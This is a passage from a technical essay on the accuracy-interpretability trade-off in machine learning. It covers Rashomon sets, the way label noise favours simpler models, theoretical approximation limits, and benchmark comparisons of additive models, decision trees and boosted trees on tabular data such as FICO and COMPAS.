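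The error rate is not a smooth loss, because scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are close but can lead to opposite decisions. For classifiers, distance can instead be defined as the share of training examples on which two models disagree. Each disagreement changes the number of errors by at most one, so the losses differ by at most the distance, and $K=1$. This bound can be much larger than the actual difference in loss. In the original 80-person example, the two near-best rules disagree about 20 people, a distance of 0.25, but their losses differ by only 0.025. Outcomes in that group are almost evenly split, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Such cancellation is common when outcomes are noisy, but the covering argument does not account for it.

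### What the size of the set adds

If every near-best complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one. That neighbour's loss is at most $K\delta$ above the minimum, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever $K\delta\le\theta$. Semenova and colleagues prove this as a separate theorem, using only one complex model. The existence of a simple near-best model therefore depends on the covering assumption and holds even if the set is small. Under the same assumption, a larger set contains more simple models, which gives a developer more choice.

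A defender of the argument can reply that the assumption is stronger than necessary. Only one complex model with a loss within $\theta-K\delta$ of the best needs to lie near the simple class. Even if the best model is very intricate, a slightly worse one may resemble a short tree, and a larger set is more likely to contain such a model. But more models improve the chances only if they differ in relevant ways. A set can be large because it contains many variants of one complicated model. In the 80-person example with the swapped outcomes, both good rules are far from every one-input rule.

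Rudin uses polynomials to argue that if the Rashomon set contains a large enough ball of functions around a polynomial, it may include a polynomial of lower degree. How large the ball must be depends on the function. Between 0 and 1, the straight line closest to $x^2$ is $x-\tfrac18$, which is off by up to 0.125, so a smaller ball around $x^2$ contains no straight line. Other functions can be simplified with much less error. By a formula that Semenova and colleagues cite, a polynomial of degree 30 can match $x^{100}$ to within about 0.002 everywhere between −1 and 1, though few people would find a polynomial of that degree readable.

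Rudin and colleagues argue that the covering assumption generally holds for decision trees, because trees can approximate any function, sparse trees cover deeper ones, and any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. That equivalence is real, but the single tree can be very deep. For example, 100 trees of depth three can be merged by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every new leaf, and so on, which gives a depth of up to 300. The covering assumption requires a shallow tree near every good deep one, which the equivalence doesn't provide.

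That can fail completely. Suppose the outcome is positive only when an odd number of seven yes-or-no inputs are yes, and all combinations are equally common. A decision tree of depth seven can classify every case correctly. Every tree of depth six or less is wrong half the time, because each path leaves at least one input unchecked and that input can reverse the answer. Loan defaults are unlikely to follow such a rule, and the seven-leaf tree for the FICO data does about as well as boosted trees. Whether simple models lie close to the good complex ones depends on the task. Rudin makes this a condition, requiring the simple class to represent the complex one "sufficiently well".

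### How the number of inputs matters

For some classes it is possible to calculate how many pieces a simple model needs to get within $\delta$ of a complex one. A decision tree that predicts a number divides the space of inputs into boxes and gives one constant answer in each. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, derives how many boxes are enough. Scale all $d$ inputs to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the complex model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Cut each axis into $m$ equal parts, which gives $N=m^d$ small cubes, and let the simple model give the complex model's answer at the centre of each cube. No point is further than $\sqrt d/(2m)$ from the centre of its cube, so

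$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{L\sqrt d}{2m}\ =\ \frac{L\sqrt d}{2}\,N^{-1/d}$$

Semenova and colleagues list a bound with the same $N^{-1/d}$ among their examples of classes that approximate others well. The bound guarantees a good approximation only when $d$ is small. With the constants set to one, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes $10^d$ pieces, which is 100 in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. With Rao's constants and $L=1$, it takes 64 pieces in two dimensions and about 1.1 trillion in ten. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, and with $N=32$, $N^{-1/d}$ is 0.18 in two dimensions and 0.71 in ten. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.71 is useless, because always predicting 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

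These figures describe the worst case, and real tasks can be much easier. If the output depends on only two of the ten inputs, a tree can ignore the other eight and needs only 100 pieces. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, cite proofs that CART can exploit this when each relevant input contributes separately to the outcome. Its error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, even if the number of irrelevant inputs grows exponentially with the number of examples. Inputs may also be so closely related, as height, weight and shoe size are, that the data occupy only a small part of the space. And 10,000 training examples can occupy at most 10,000 of the 10 billion boxes, so a model needs far fewer pieces to fit the training data closely, although 10,000 would still be too many to read.

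Choosing the shapes of the pieces to suit the function also helps. Davydov, Kozynenko and Skorokhodov (2019) study how much in *Optimal approximation order of piecewise constants on convex partitions*. If the pieces are roughly as wide as they are long, the error can't fall faster than $N^{-1/d}$ for any smooth function that isn't constant. With long, thin pieces, it can fall as $N^{-2/(d+1)}$. The method divides the space into cubes, then slices each cube at right angles to the direction in which the function changes fastest. With constants set to one, an error of 0.1 now takes about 32 pieces in two dimensions and 316,000 in ten. That is far fewer than before, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Slanted cuts also require questions that combine several inputs, such as whether three times a person's age plus twice their income exceeds some value. An ordinary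 decision tree asks about one input at a time, so it can't make these cuts.

If the pieces can have any shape, the number needed for a given error does not depend on the number of input variables. Semenova and colleagues cite an error bound of $1/(2N)$ for $N$ pieces when outputs are between 0 and 1, so five pieces are enough for an error of at most 0.1. But one of those pieces is "all inputs for which the complex model's output is between 0.2 and 0.4", and a person would need the complex model to tell which inputs belong to that piece. A model with few pieces is simple only if the pieces also have short descriptions.

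### When a readable model must do worse

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a case where the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Dziugaite and colleagues showed that restricting the class of models can raise or lower the error, depending on the task and the amount of data. Other researchers have since proved more specific results for particular kinds of interpretable model.

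In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a fixed rule that assigns every input one correct answer. They show that every combination of a rule and a set of simple questions the tree can ask falls into exactly one of three cases. Their example is the rule "the point lies inside this circle".

- No tree gets arbitrarily close on all data. This happens if the questions can only be about a point's horizontal position, because they cannot separate a point inside the circle from one directly above it and outside.
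- Some tree reaches any desired accuracy on any data, but no limit on depth works for all data. This happens if the tree can ask on which side of any straight line a point lies. As the data crowd around the edge of the circle, the tree needs more and more lines.
- One fixed depth is enough for all data and every level of accuracy. This happens with the same questions if no data fall in a thin ring just outside the circle. A polygon with a fixed number of sides then fits between the inner and outer edges of the ring.

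Bressan and colleagues prove that, as long as the set of available questions is not too rich, there is no intermediate case in which the necessary depth grows steadily as the required error shrinks. Suppose that trees of some fixed depth can always beat a coin flip by a fixed margin, whatever the data. Then a majority vote among a fixed number of those trees classifies every point in any finite sample correctly, and the vote can be written as one tree of fixed depth. If no fixed depth guarantees even that margin, then for any proposed limit on depth, a suitable mixture of difficult data sets requires a deeper tree.

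The fixed depth need not be small. The rule about an odd number of seven inputs belongs to the favourable case because a depth of seven is enough for all data. Trees of depth six, however, may do no better than a coin flip. The unfavourable case also doesn't settle what happens on a particular task, because the data may lie far from the edge of the circle.

Tan and colleagues prove that using a tree can reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on how much data is available. They consider outcomes that are the sum of $s$ smooth curves, one for each relevant input, plus noise. The squared error of a tree falls no faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Additive methods, which are designed for sums of curves, can achieve about $s/n^{2/3}$. With ten relevant inputs and constants set to one, a tree needs a trillion examples to reach an error of 0.01, while an additive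 method needs about 32,000.

Better search can't close this gap, because the result holds even for the best possible division of the space into boxes. The tree is inefficient because each leaf's prediction uses only the examples in that leaf. The proof assumes that one set of data determines the boxes and another determines the predictions, whereas many tree programs use the same data for both. For regulation, the result is mainly a warning against equating "interpretable" with one kind of model. A rule that allowed only decision trees could greatly reduce accuracy on such data. Allowing generalized additive models as well would avoid this loss, since their form fits the data. But a generalized additive model can't express "exactly one of two inputs is yes", which a tree can express with four leaves.

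The clearest proven price comes from clustering, the task of sorting points into $k$ groups with no outcome to predict. In the version called k-medians, the cost is the total distance from the points to the centres of their groups. A readable clustering is a tree with $k$ leaves that asks about one input at a time. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, show that the best readable clustering costs at most

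$$1+\Big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{k-1}\Big)$$

times as much as the best unrestricted one. For 100 groups this is about 6.2. They also construct data for which the ratio is at least about $\ln k$, so the limit can't be much lower. In k-means, which uses squared distances, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to $k$.

An earlier construction that Gupta and colleagues describe shows how requiring a readable clustering can increase the total distance between points and their centres. It places $k$ centres at random corners of a cube with $d$ dimensions and surrounds each with $d$ points, each one unit away along a different axis. Without restrictions, every point can be grouped with the centre one unit away. Any cut on a single input separates one point in each affected group from its centre and leaves it about $d/2$ from any other centre. A tree with $k$ leaves needs at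 least $\log_2 k$ levels of cuts, so the total distance is at least about $\tfrac12\log_2 k$ times the unrestricted total. Such data are contrived, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good readable clusterings. However, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee finding a readable clustering within a factor of about $\tfrac12\ln k$ of the best readable one.

Rao takes a more general approach and measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Any model with a substantially shorter program must differ from the original model on at least one input, because otherwise the shorter program would compute the original too. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error in those explanations. This conclusion applies to explaining a complex model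 that is already in use. Developers who replace the model with a simple one don't need the two to agree. A difference on one input may do no harm, and on a noisy task two models can disagree often and still be equally accurate.

Dziugaite and colleagues also identify a case in which restricting the class of models can both raise the minimum error and weaken the guarantee against overfitting. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ bound on overfitting, where $d$ is again the richness of the class and $m$ the number of examples, can improve to about $d/m$ if the class contains a nearly perfect model. Take 10,000 examples, a complex class with $d=100$ that contains such a model, and a simple class with $d=10$ that doesn't. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for the complex class and 0.032 for the simple one. On a noisy task, no class contains a nearly perfect model, so the complex class doesn't get the tighter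 bound.

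## Noise in the data and why it favours simple models

The arguments in the last section depend on a large Rashomon set, a simple class close to the complex one, or both, but they don't explain why real data should provide either. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether they happen to find a job. In the proposed explanation, noise raises the variance of the loss, which makes models do worse on new data than in training. The analyst notices this and switches to a smaller model class, where a larger share of the models is near-best.

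### What random labels do to the loss

The main theorems treat noise as random flips. Each example has a label, the recorded outcome, and chance reverses it with a probability $\rho$ below one half. Suppose a model $f$ is wrong on a share $L(f)$ of cases before the flips. Afterwards it counts as wrong if it was wrong and the label stayed the same, or if it was right and the label flipped. Its expected error is therefore

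$$L_\rho(f)=(1-\rho)L(f)+\rho\,(1-L(f))=(1-2\rho)L(f)+\rho$$

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a model's error rises from 10% to 26%. The loss on one example is either 0 or 1, so its variance is the error times one minus the error, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that this variance always rises with the flip rate $\rho$ for a model that beats random guessing. They prove similar results for noise whose rate differs between inputs and for noise near the boundary between two bell-shaped clusters.

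The same formula shows that noise narrows the gaps between models, which matters more for how much accuracy is lost by requiring a simple one. Suppose a complex model has an error of 5% and a simple one has 10%. After 30% of the labels are flipped at random, their errors are 32% and 34%, so the gap falls from five points to two. Every gap shrinks by the factor $1-2\rho$, and the ranking of the models stays the same. A tolerance of $\theta$ on the noisy data therefore admits exactly the models that a tolerance of $\theta/(1-2\rho)$ admits on the clean data. In terms of expected loss, the Rashomon set grows even if the analyst keeps the same tolerance.

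### From variance to a smaller class

For the second step, Semenova and colleagues prove a bound on overfitting for models in the true Rashomon set. Let $N$ be the number of models in that set, $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of the loss among them and $n$ the number of training examples. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every one of these models satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\ \le\ \frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}}$$

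For 1,000 models, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the bound from 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points. With a million examples, the bound for the noisier data is only 0.2 points. The variance of a loss that is either 0 or 1 can't exceed 0.25, so the number of examples can change the bound far more than noise can. A higher bound doesn't prove that models overfit more.

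No theorem covers the third step, because it concerns what analysts do. In a supporting experiment, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in four real data sets and trained CART trees. At a fixed depth, the gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy widened as noise increased. Cross-validation, which compares settings by repeatedly holding out part of the training data, then favoured shallower trees and, for boosted trees, fewer trees.

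But an analyst can also reduce variance by averaging the predictions of many trees, as a random forest does, which makes the model larger. Even a smaller collection of boosted trees may be too large for a person to read.

For the fourth step, Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon ratio is lower for full trees of depth $d+1$ than for full trees of depth $d$. The proof assumes that at least $d$ of the inputs are too weak to produce a near-best tree on their own. It also assumes that every leaf of every near-best tree classifies at least $\theta n$ more examples correctly than incorrectly. They consider both assumptions typical in practice, but the second is demanding. Across the whole tree, correct answers exceed wrong ones by $n(1-2\hat L)$, so the tree can have at most $(1-2\hat L)/\theta$ leaves. If the error $\hat L$ is 30% and the tolerance $\theta$ is 5%, the limit is eight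 leaves, or a depth of three, and more noise lowers it further.

Measurements suggest that the pattern also holds in cases the proof doesn't cover. The ratio fell on 14 data sets as tree depth rose from one to seven, and a similar ratio for linear models fell on six data sets as the number of inputs used rose from one to four. The ratio compares models only within their class, so the evidence that the best small model can perform nearly as well as larger ones has to come from the cross-validation in step three.

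Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same model class. Semenova and colleagues used TreeFARMS to list near-best trees of depth four on 12 data sets while flipping up to 25% of the labels. On average, both the number of trees and the number of distinct prediction patterns rose with noise. Data sets that were already noisy, such as COMPAS and FICO, had larger Rashomon sets than cleaner ones such as Car Evaluation and Monks-1.

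They also measured pattern diversity, the average share of examples on which two near-best patterns disagree. It rose on most of the data sets. The theorem about it shows only that an upper limit rises:

$$\text{diversity}\ \le\ 2(\hat L+\theta)(1-\hat L-\theta)+2\theta$$

Here $\hat L$ is the lowest training loss. At a tolerance of 3%, the limit is 21% when that loss is 5%, and 50.2% when it is 30%. Diversity cannot exceed 50% by definition, so the limit is uninformative for very noisy data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a Rashomon set can be large even when its members make nearly the same predictions.

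### How much simpler the best model becomes

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, put a number on the simplification. If each leaf again has a price $\lambda$, the expected score of a tree with $R(f)$ leaves on noisy labels is

$$(1-2\rho)L(f)+\rho+\lambda R(f)$$

The added $\rho$ is the same for every tree. Dividing the rest by $1-2\rho$ gives the score on clean labels with a penalty of $\lambda/(1-2\rho)$ per leaf. Flipping 25% of the labels therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty per leaf. In the earlier 80-person example, a third leaf reduced the loss by 0.025, which outweighed the penalty of 0.02. It no longer does once noise flips more than 10% of the labels. The result holds for any model class and any penalty on complexity, as long as the loss is the error rate.

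Boner and colleagues tested this on four data sets about reoffending and four about credit, at flip rates of up to 30%. The theorem concerns the average over all possible flips, so they combined 250 randomly flipped copies of each training set and searched for the best tree on the combined data. As noise increased, the best tree for Broward County's reoffending records shrank from nine leaves to about four. Tree sizes closely followed the prediction, and accuracy on the original test data barely changed. The trees were small even before noise was added, and Boner and colleagues report that trees with four to ten leaves matched black-box accuracy on all eight data sets.

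This result means that choosing a simpler model on noisy data adds only a little error. Label flips don't change the ranking of models, so when noise leads the program to choose a smaller tree, that tree has a higher expected error than the one it replaces, on both noisy and clean labels. The increase on noisy labels is at most $\lambda$, the penalty per leaf, for each leaf saved. For Broward County, $\lambda$ was 0.0038, so dropping five leaves raised this error by at most 1.9 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that the penalty is fixed, but an analyst who has plenty of data and wants the highest possible accuracy could set a lower one.

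Boner and colleagues also prove that, if noise changes the best tree enough, the models that enter the Rashomon set are simpler than the best model for clean data, and those that leave are more complex than the best model for noisy data. In an experiment on nine data sets about reoffending and finance, the near-best trees became smaller, but their total number fell from 905 without added noise to 417 at a 30% flip rate. So when each leaf carries a fixed penalty, noise can make the trees in a Rashomon set both simpler and fewer.

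### Rudin's division and the cases that strain it

Rudin applies her argument to noisy tasks such as predicting loan default, not to tasks such as recognising a chair. She considers the two kinds of task different enough to be separate subfields of machine learning. Neural networks, she writes, have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". She accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in computer vision and language, which she counts as non-noisy and where very complex networks dominate.

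Large networks also have many solutions that perform almost equally well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes networks that perform equally well on the training objective but have different internal mechanisms. Large networks have many such solutions because they have more parameters than the data can determine, and this is no reason to expect that one of the solutions is a small model.

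Rudin and colleagues make the bolder claim that knowing a task is noisy is enough to tell, before seeing any data, whether simple and accurate models will exist. Next-word prediction is a counterexample. Many words can follow "she opened the", so the task is noisy by Rudin's definition, yet large networks do far better at it than any small model.

One reason is the amount of data. Flips shrink the gap between two models by the factor $1-2\rho$, so detecting the gap takes roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many examples, which is four times as many at 25% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. A developer with enough text can supply those examples. Parikh notes that the multiplicity caused by noise and small samples fades as data accumulate. The analyst then never sees the overfitting that would lead them to choose a smaller class of models. Smaller data sets show a similar tendency. *The Shape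 of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, the more complex models, on 36 data sets. In 15 cases the learning curves crossed, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and trees ahead on large ones.

The loss also matters. Language models are trained to give a high probability to the word that actually comes next, and their loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next word and $q$ is the model's, the expected loss is

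$$H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the word is and is the same for every model. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If two words are equally likely, a model that gives each of them 50% and a model that gives them 90% and 10% will both guess wrong half the time, but their average losses are 1 and 1.74 bits. A better model therefore lowers this loss even where it can't reduce the error rate. The theorem about leaf prices covers only the error rate, and Boner and colleagues leave logarithmic losses to future work.

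Rudin could reply that she meant language tasks with one right answer, such as factual questions. The division would then still hold for those tasks, but next-word prediction would still show that noise alone doesn't make a small model sufficient.

Rudin and colleagues mention lesion detection in medical images as a case where models can be 100% accurate, but the label on a scan may be a doctor's uncertain judgement. Semenova and colleagues cite label noise of 8.0% to 38.5% in real data sets, but their sources for that range are about deep networks and image classification, a field that Rudin later called non-noisy.

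The two positions are compatible if we separate chance in the world from mistakes in the records. When chance decides whether a borrower defaults, the small gap between models is the true gap. But when a patient has a disease and someone has mislabelled the scan, the true gap is larger than the gap measured against the labels. Suppose that 38.5% of labels are wrong at random, a network errs on 2% of patients and a small tree errs on 30%. Measured against the labels, the two error rates are about 39% and 45%. The gap appears to be about six percentage points instead of 28, so a restriction to simple models would seem to sacrifice much less accuracy than it does.

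A task can have a simple solution even when it involves no noise. In one game without chance, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning rule is to leave a multiple of four counters. Chess also involves no chance, but nobody knows a short winning rule for it.

Some tasks that aren't noisy also have large Rashomon sets. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the classes lie far apart. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) varies the noise by moving two bell-shaped clouds of points closer together or further apart. A simple version has two equally common classes in a plane, each forming a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The models are all the straight lines through the midpoint between the clouds, with either side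 assigned to either class.

| Distance between centres | Lowest error | Share of models within 3 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 42% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 29% |

The Rashomon ratio is high when the outcomes are almost pure chance, falls as they become more predictable, and rises again when the classes barely overlap. The best possible model is a straight line in all three cases, so in this example its simplicity does not depend on the amount of noise.

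### Noise, the number of inputs and their quality

Economists use a measure called completeness that helps to separate the effect of noise from the effect of a model's form. *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines it as the share of the possible reduction in error that a model achieves:

$$\kappa=\frac{e(\text{baseline})-e(\text{model})}{e(\text{baseline})-e(\text{best})}$$

Here $e$ is the expected error and the baseline is a crude guess. Random flips shrink the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so completeness stays the same. In the earlier example, the complex model's error was 5% and the simple model's was 10%. If the baseline is a coin flip and the complex model is the best possible, the simple model's completeness is 89%, both before and after 30% flips. The shrinking gap between errors can therefore explain why a simple model trails by only a few points, but not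 why it captures most of what is predictable.

In studies of human behaviour, which is very noisy, models vary widely in completeness, the share of predictable variation they capture. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) examined sequences that people made up to look random. Existing behavioural theories captured only about 15% of the variation that a machine-learning benchmark could predict. A structured model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) captured over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and in choices between earlier and later payments, and 70% in choices between options with several attributes.

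*A Random Rule Model* (2026) most clearly separates the effect of noise from the effect of a model's form. It compares two structured models on the same choice data. One achieved about 97% of a flexible benchmark's improvement over the baseline, and the other about 27%. The noise and inputs were the same for both, so the difference came from the form of the model. Researchers proposed these models as theories and did not search exhaustively for the best one, so a low figure doesn't prove that no good simple model exists.

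*REALITrees* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the noise in the labels separately from the form of the underlying rule. It uses 20 yes-or-no inputs and generates outcomes from a mixture of two rules. A small tree can express the first ("exactly one of these two inputs is yes"), but the second is based on a weighted sum of the inputs, which suits trees badly. One series of trials changes the mixture, and another flips between 5% and 45% of the labels. The experiment tests a method for choosing which examples to label, but the same design could measure how much accuracy small trees lose because of noise and how much they lose because the rule suits them badly.

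Whether a simple model will do well depends less on the number of inputs than on whether a few of them, singly or in simple combinations, contain most of the information. A photograph may have a million pixels, but their average brightness is often enough to tell day from night. The odd-number rule has only seven inputs, yet no tree of depth six can represent it. In the game with counters, a tree that can test only whether the pile is larger than some number needs 50 leaves to classify piles of 1 to 100, but it needs only two if "divisible by four" is one of its inputs.

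Tables of records often contain several inputs that predict about equally well. Boner and colleagues scored each input by how well it alone ranks positive cases above negative ones. On 19 data sets, at least 95% of the near-best trees used one or more of the inputs that scored within 0.05 of the top score. Noise makes more inputs look equally good because it lowers the score of a strong input faster than that of a weak one.

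In the FICO data, one of the 23 inputs is itself an estimate of the borrower's risk. When Rudin and colleagues shuffled its values, the loss of the boosted trees rose by 18%, but that of the additive risk model rose by only 1%, so the other inputs must contain much of the same information. People had already chosen and calculated these inputs because they are relevant to credit, whereas a single pixel carries almost no information about whether a photograph contains a chair.

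## How often simple models match complex ones on tabular data

Researchers have compared simple and complex models on hundreds of tabular datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default, readable additive models usually score within about one point of the best model of any kind. Single decision trees and linear models often trail by more. All three types can score far below the best model when the outcome follows an intricate rule with little noise.

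### Loan defaults and re-arrests

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition with Google and five universities. Entrants had to predict loan defaults with a black box, a model too complex for a person to follow, and then explain its predictions. Logistic regression, which is interpretable, was right 73.1% of the time on these data, while boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network were each right about 72% of the time. Of the seven kinds of model compared, only the two-layer additive risk model was more accurate than logistic regression. Rudin and colleagues write that the organisers thought no interpretable model could be as accurate as a black box.

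An even smaller additive model uses 11 of the 23 inputs. Each input adds points to the borrower's score, and the total gives the risk of default. A program built this model in about three seconds, and the model was 72.4% accurate in cross-validation. It is about as accurate as the seven-leaf tree from the same data, even though the tree combines inputs and the additive model treats each one separately.

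Rudin and colleagues make a weak inference when they argue that if simple models succeed even on data from a black-box competition, they should succeed on many other high-stakes problems. The organisers wanted to test explanations, so they had no need to pick data that simple models handle badly, and credit specialists had already designed the inputs.

The other well-known case concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and criminal records for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. CORELS, a program that Rudin and others developed to find the best short list of rules, produced this one from the records:

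1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The list is right for about two people in three, and so is COMPAS, which has 137 inputs. Dressel and Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was about 65% accurate, while a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was about 67% accurate. A support vector machine with curved boundaries, which is much more flexible, also reached about 65%.

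Police re-arrested about 45% of these people within two years, so predicting that no one would be re-arrested would be right about 55% of the time. The simple and complex models are about equally poor, so requiring a simple model would not measurably reduce accuracy here.

### From single cases to broad comparisons

The statistician David Hand gave an early answer to how often simple models nearly match complex ones. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), he showed that simple models often have more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on data sets from the UCI repository. If predictive power means the reduction in error compared with a crude guess, the simple model can still be noticeably less accurate. For example, if the crude guess is wrong 45% of the time and the complex model 15%, a simple model with 90%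 of the predictive power is wrong 18% of the time.

More recent comparisons have focused on generalized additive models. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven versions of them with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets, using 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. A strict trade-off would mean that accuracy always falls as interpretability rises, so their conclusion still allows a small loss of accuracy on most data sets.

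Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on a total of 430 data sets. According to these papers, the neural network performed better on 27% of the data sets, the additive model performed better on 19%, and the two performed equally well on 9%. The papers gave no clear verdict on the rest. Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores and found that neither kind was consistently better.

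Most of the networks were tiny, so these results support simple models less strongly than they appear to. In the roughly one-third of data sets for which the papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters, not counting the input layer. Modern networks for tabular data are far larger. After allowing for the year, the subject and the sizes of the data and the network, differences between papers also accounted for at least three quarters of the remaining variation in results. Much may therefore depend on how carefully each team set up its models.

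### The gap against strong competitors

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tried to measure each model at its best. They chose 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and tested 16 kinds of model, in many cases after consulting their developers. For most kinds, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several versions of a model.

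The main readable model in the benchmark is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model that builds its curves from many very small trees and can include terms for pairs of inputs. The benchmark compares it with three kinds of boosted trees, several recent neural networks and tabular foundation models. The best known of the foundation models is TabPFNv2, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables. It takes a new table's training examples as part of its input and can make predictions without further training.

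The benchmark scores models on tasks with yes-or-no outcomes by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. The table shows nine of these tasks. The linear and EBM columns give the result after tuning and averaging, while the other two columns give the best result from any version of any model in that column's group.

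| Data set | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees | Best model of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing campaign | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.9 |
| Android malware | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Bank marketing | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Blood donation | 75.5 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Customer churn | 81.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| Insurance policies | 73.6 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| German credit | 78.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
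| Credit card default | 74.5 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| Airline satisfaction | 96.5 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

These scores give the following gaps, in points of AUC.

| | EBM behind best boosted trees | EBM behind best of any kind | Linear model behind best of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Median gap | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Largest gap | 0.9 | 1.3 | 11.6 |
| Gap under one point | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

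The EBM performs nearly as well as boosted trees, which were for years the standard choice for tables. It trails the newer neural networks and foundation models by more. These figures date from June 2025, and later foundation models may have widened the gap.

The comparison with the best model of any kind overstates what a developer would lose, because the best model is identified only after the test results are known, while a developer has to choose beforehand. The highest of many uncertain scores is also often partly luck. On the nine tasks, the EBM trails RealMLP, the neural network at the top of the overall leaderboard, by a mean of only 0.3 points. That gap is probably real, because RealMLP is ahead on eight of the nine tasks, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each model were equally likely to win each task.

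Erickson and colleagues also report the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than each model's. For the EBM, this averages 14.4% over all 51 data sets. The same calculation for the nine tasks above gives about 13%, so those tasks don't seem unusually favourable to the EBM. More than half of that 13% comes from the airline data, where the EBM puts 1.4% of pairs in the wrong order and the best models 0.5%. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the EBM makes almost three times as many errors.

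Simple models look worse when judged by rank than by the size of the gaps in performance. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess, which imply that a tuned and averaged version of CatBoost, one of the boosted-tree programs, beats the EBM on about three data sets in four. The EBM should beat a random forest with default settings on more than four in five. As with the FICO data, a random forest would be a misleadingly weak comparison.

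### Where simple models fall far behind

The gaps grow when the outcome is a number instead of a yes or no. On five such tasks in the TabArena benchmark, the EBM's typical error was higher than the best model's by these amounts:

| Outcome to predict | EBM's extra error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of chemicals to fish | 5% |
| Strength of concrete | 6% |
| Activity of candidate drugs | 16% |
| Price of diamonds | at least 19% |
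| Loudness of an aerofoil in a wind tunnel | 80% |

The aerofoil data come from a physical experiment in which the same conditions produce nearly the same sound. The EBM's typical error was 1.94 decibels, against 1.07 for TabPFNv2 and 4.74 for a linear model. This fits Rudin's view that simple models do best on noisy tasks. Some data about people also have little noise. In the airline data, passengers' ratings of parts of the flight are among the inputs, and they almost determine whether passengers were satisfied overall.

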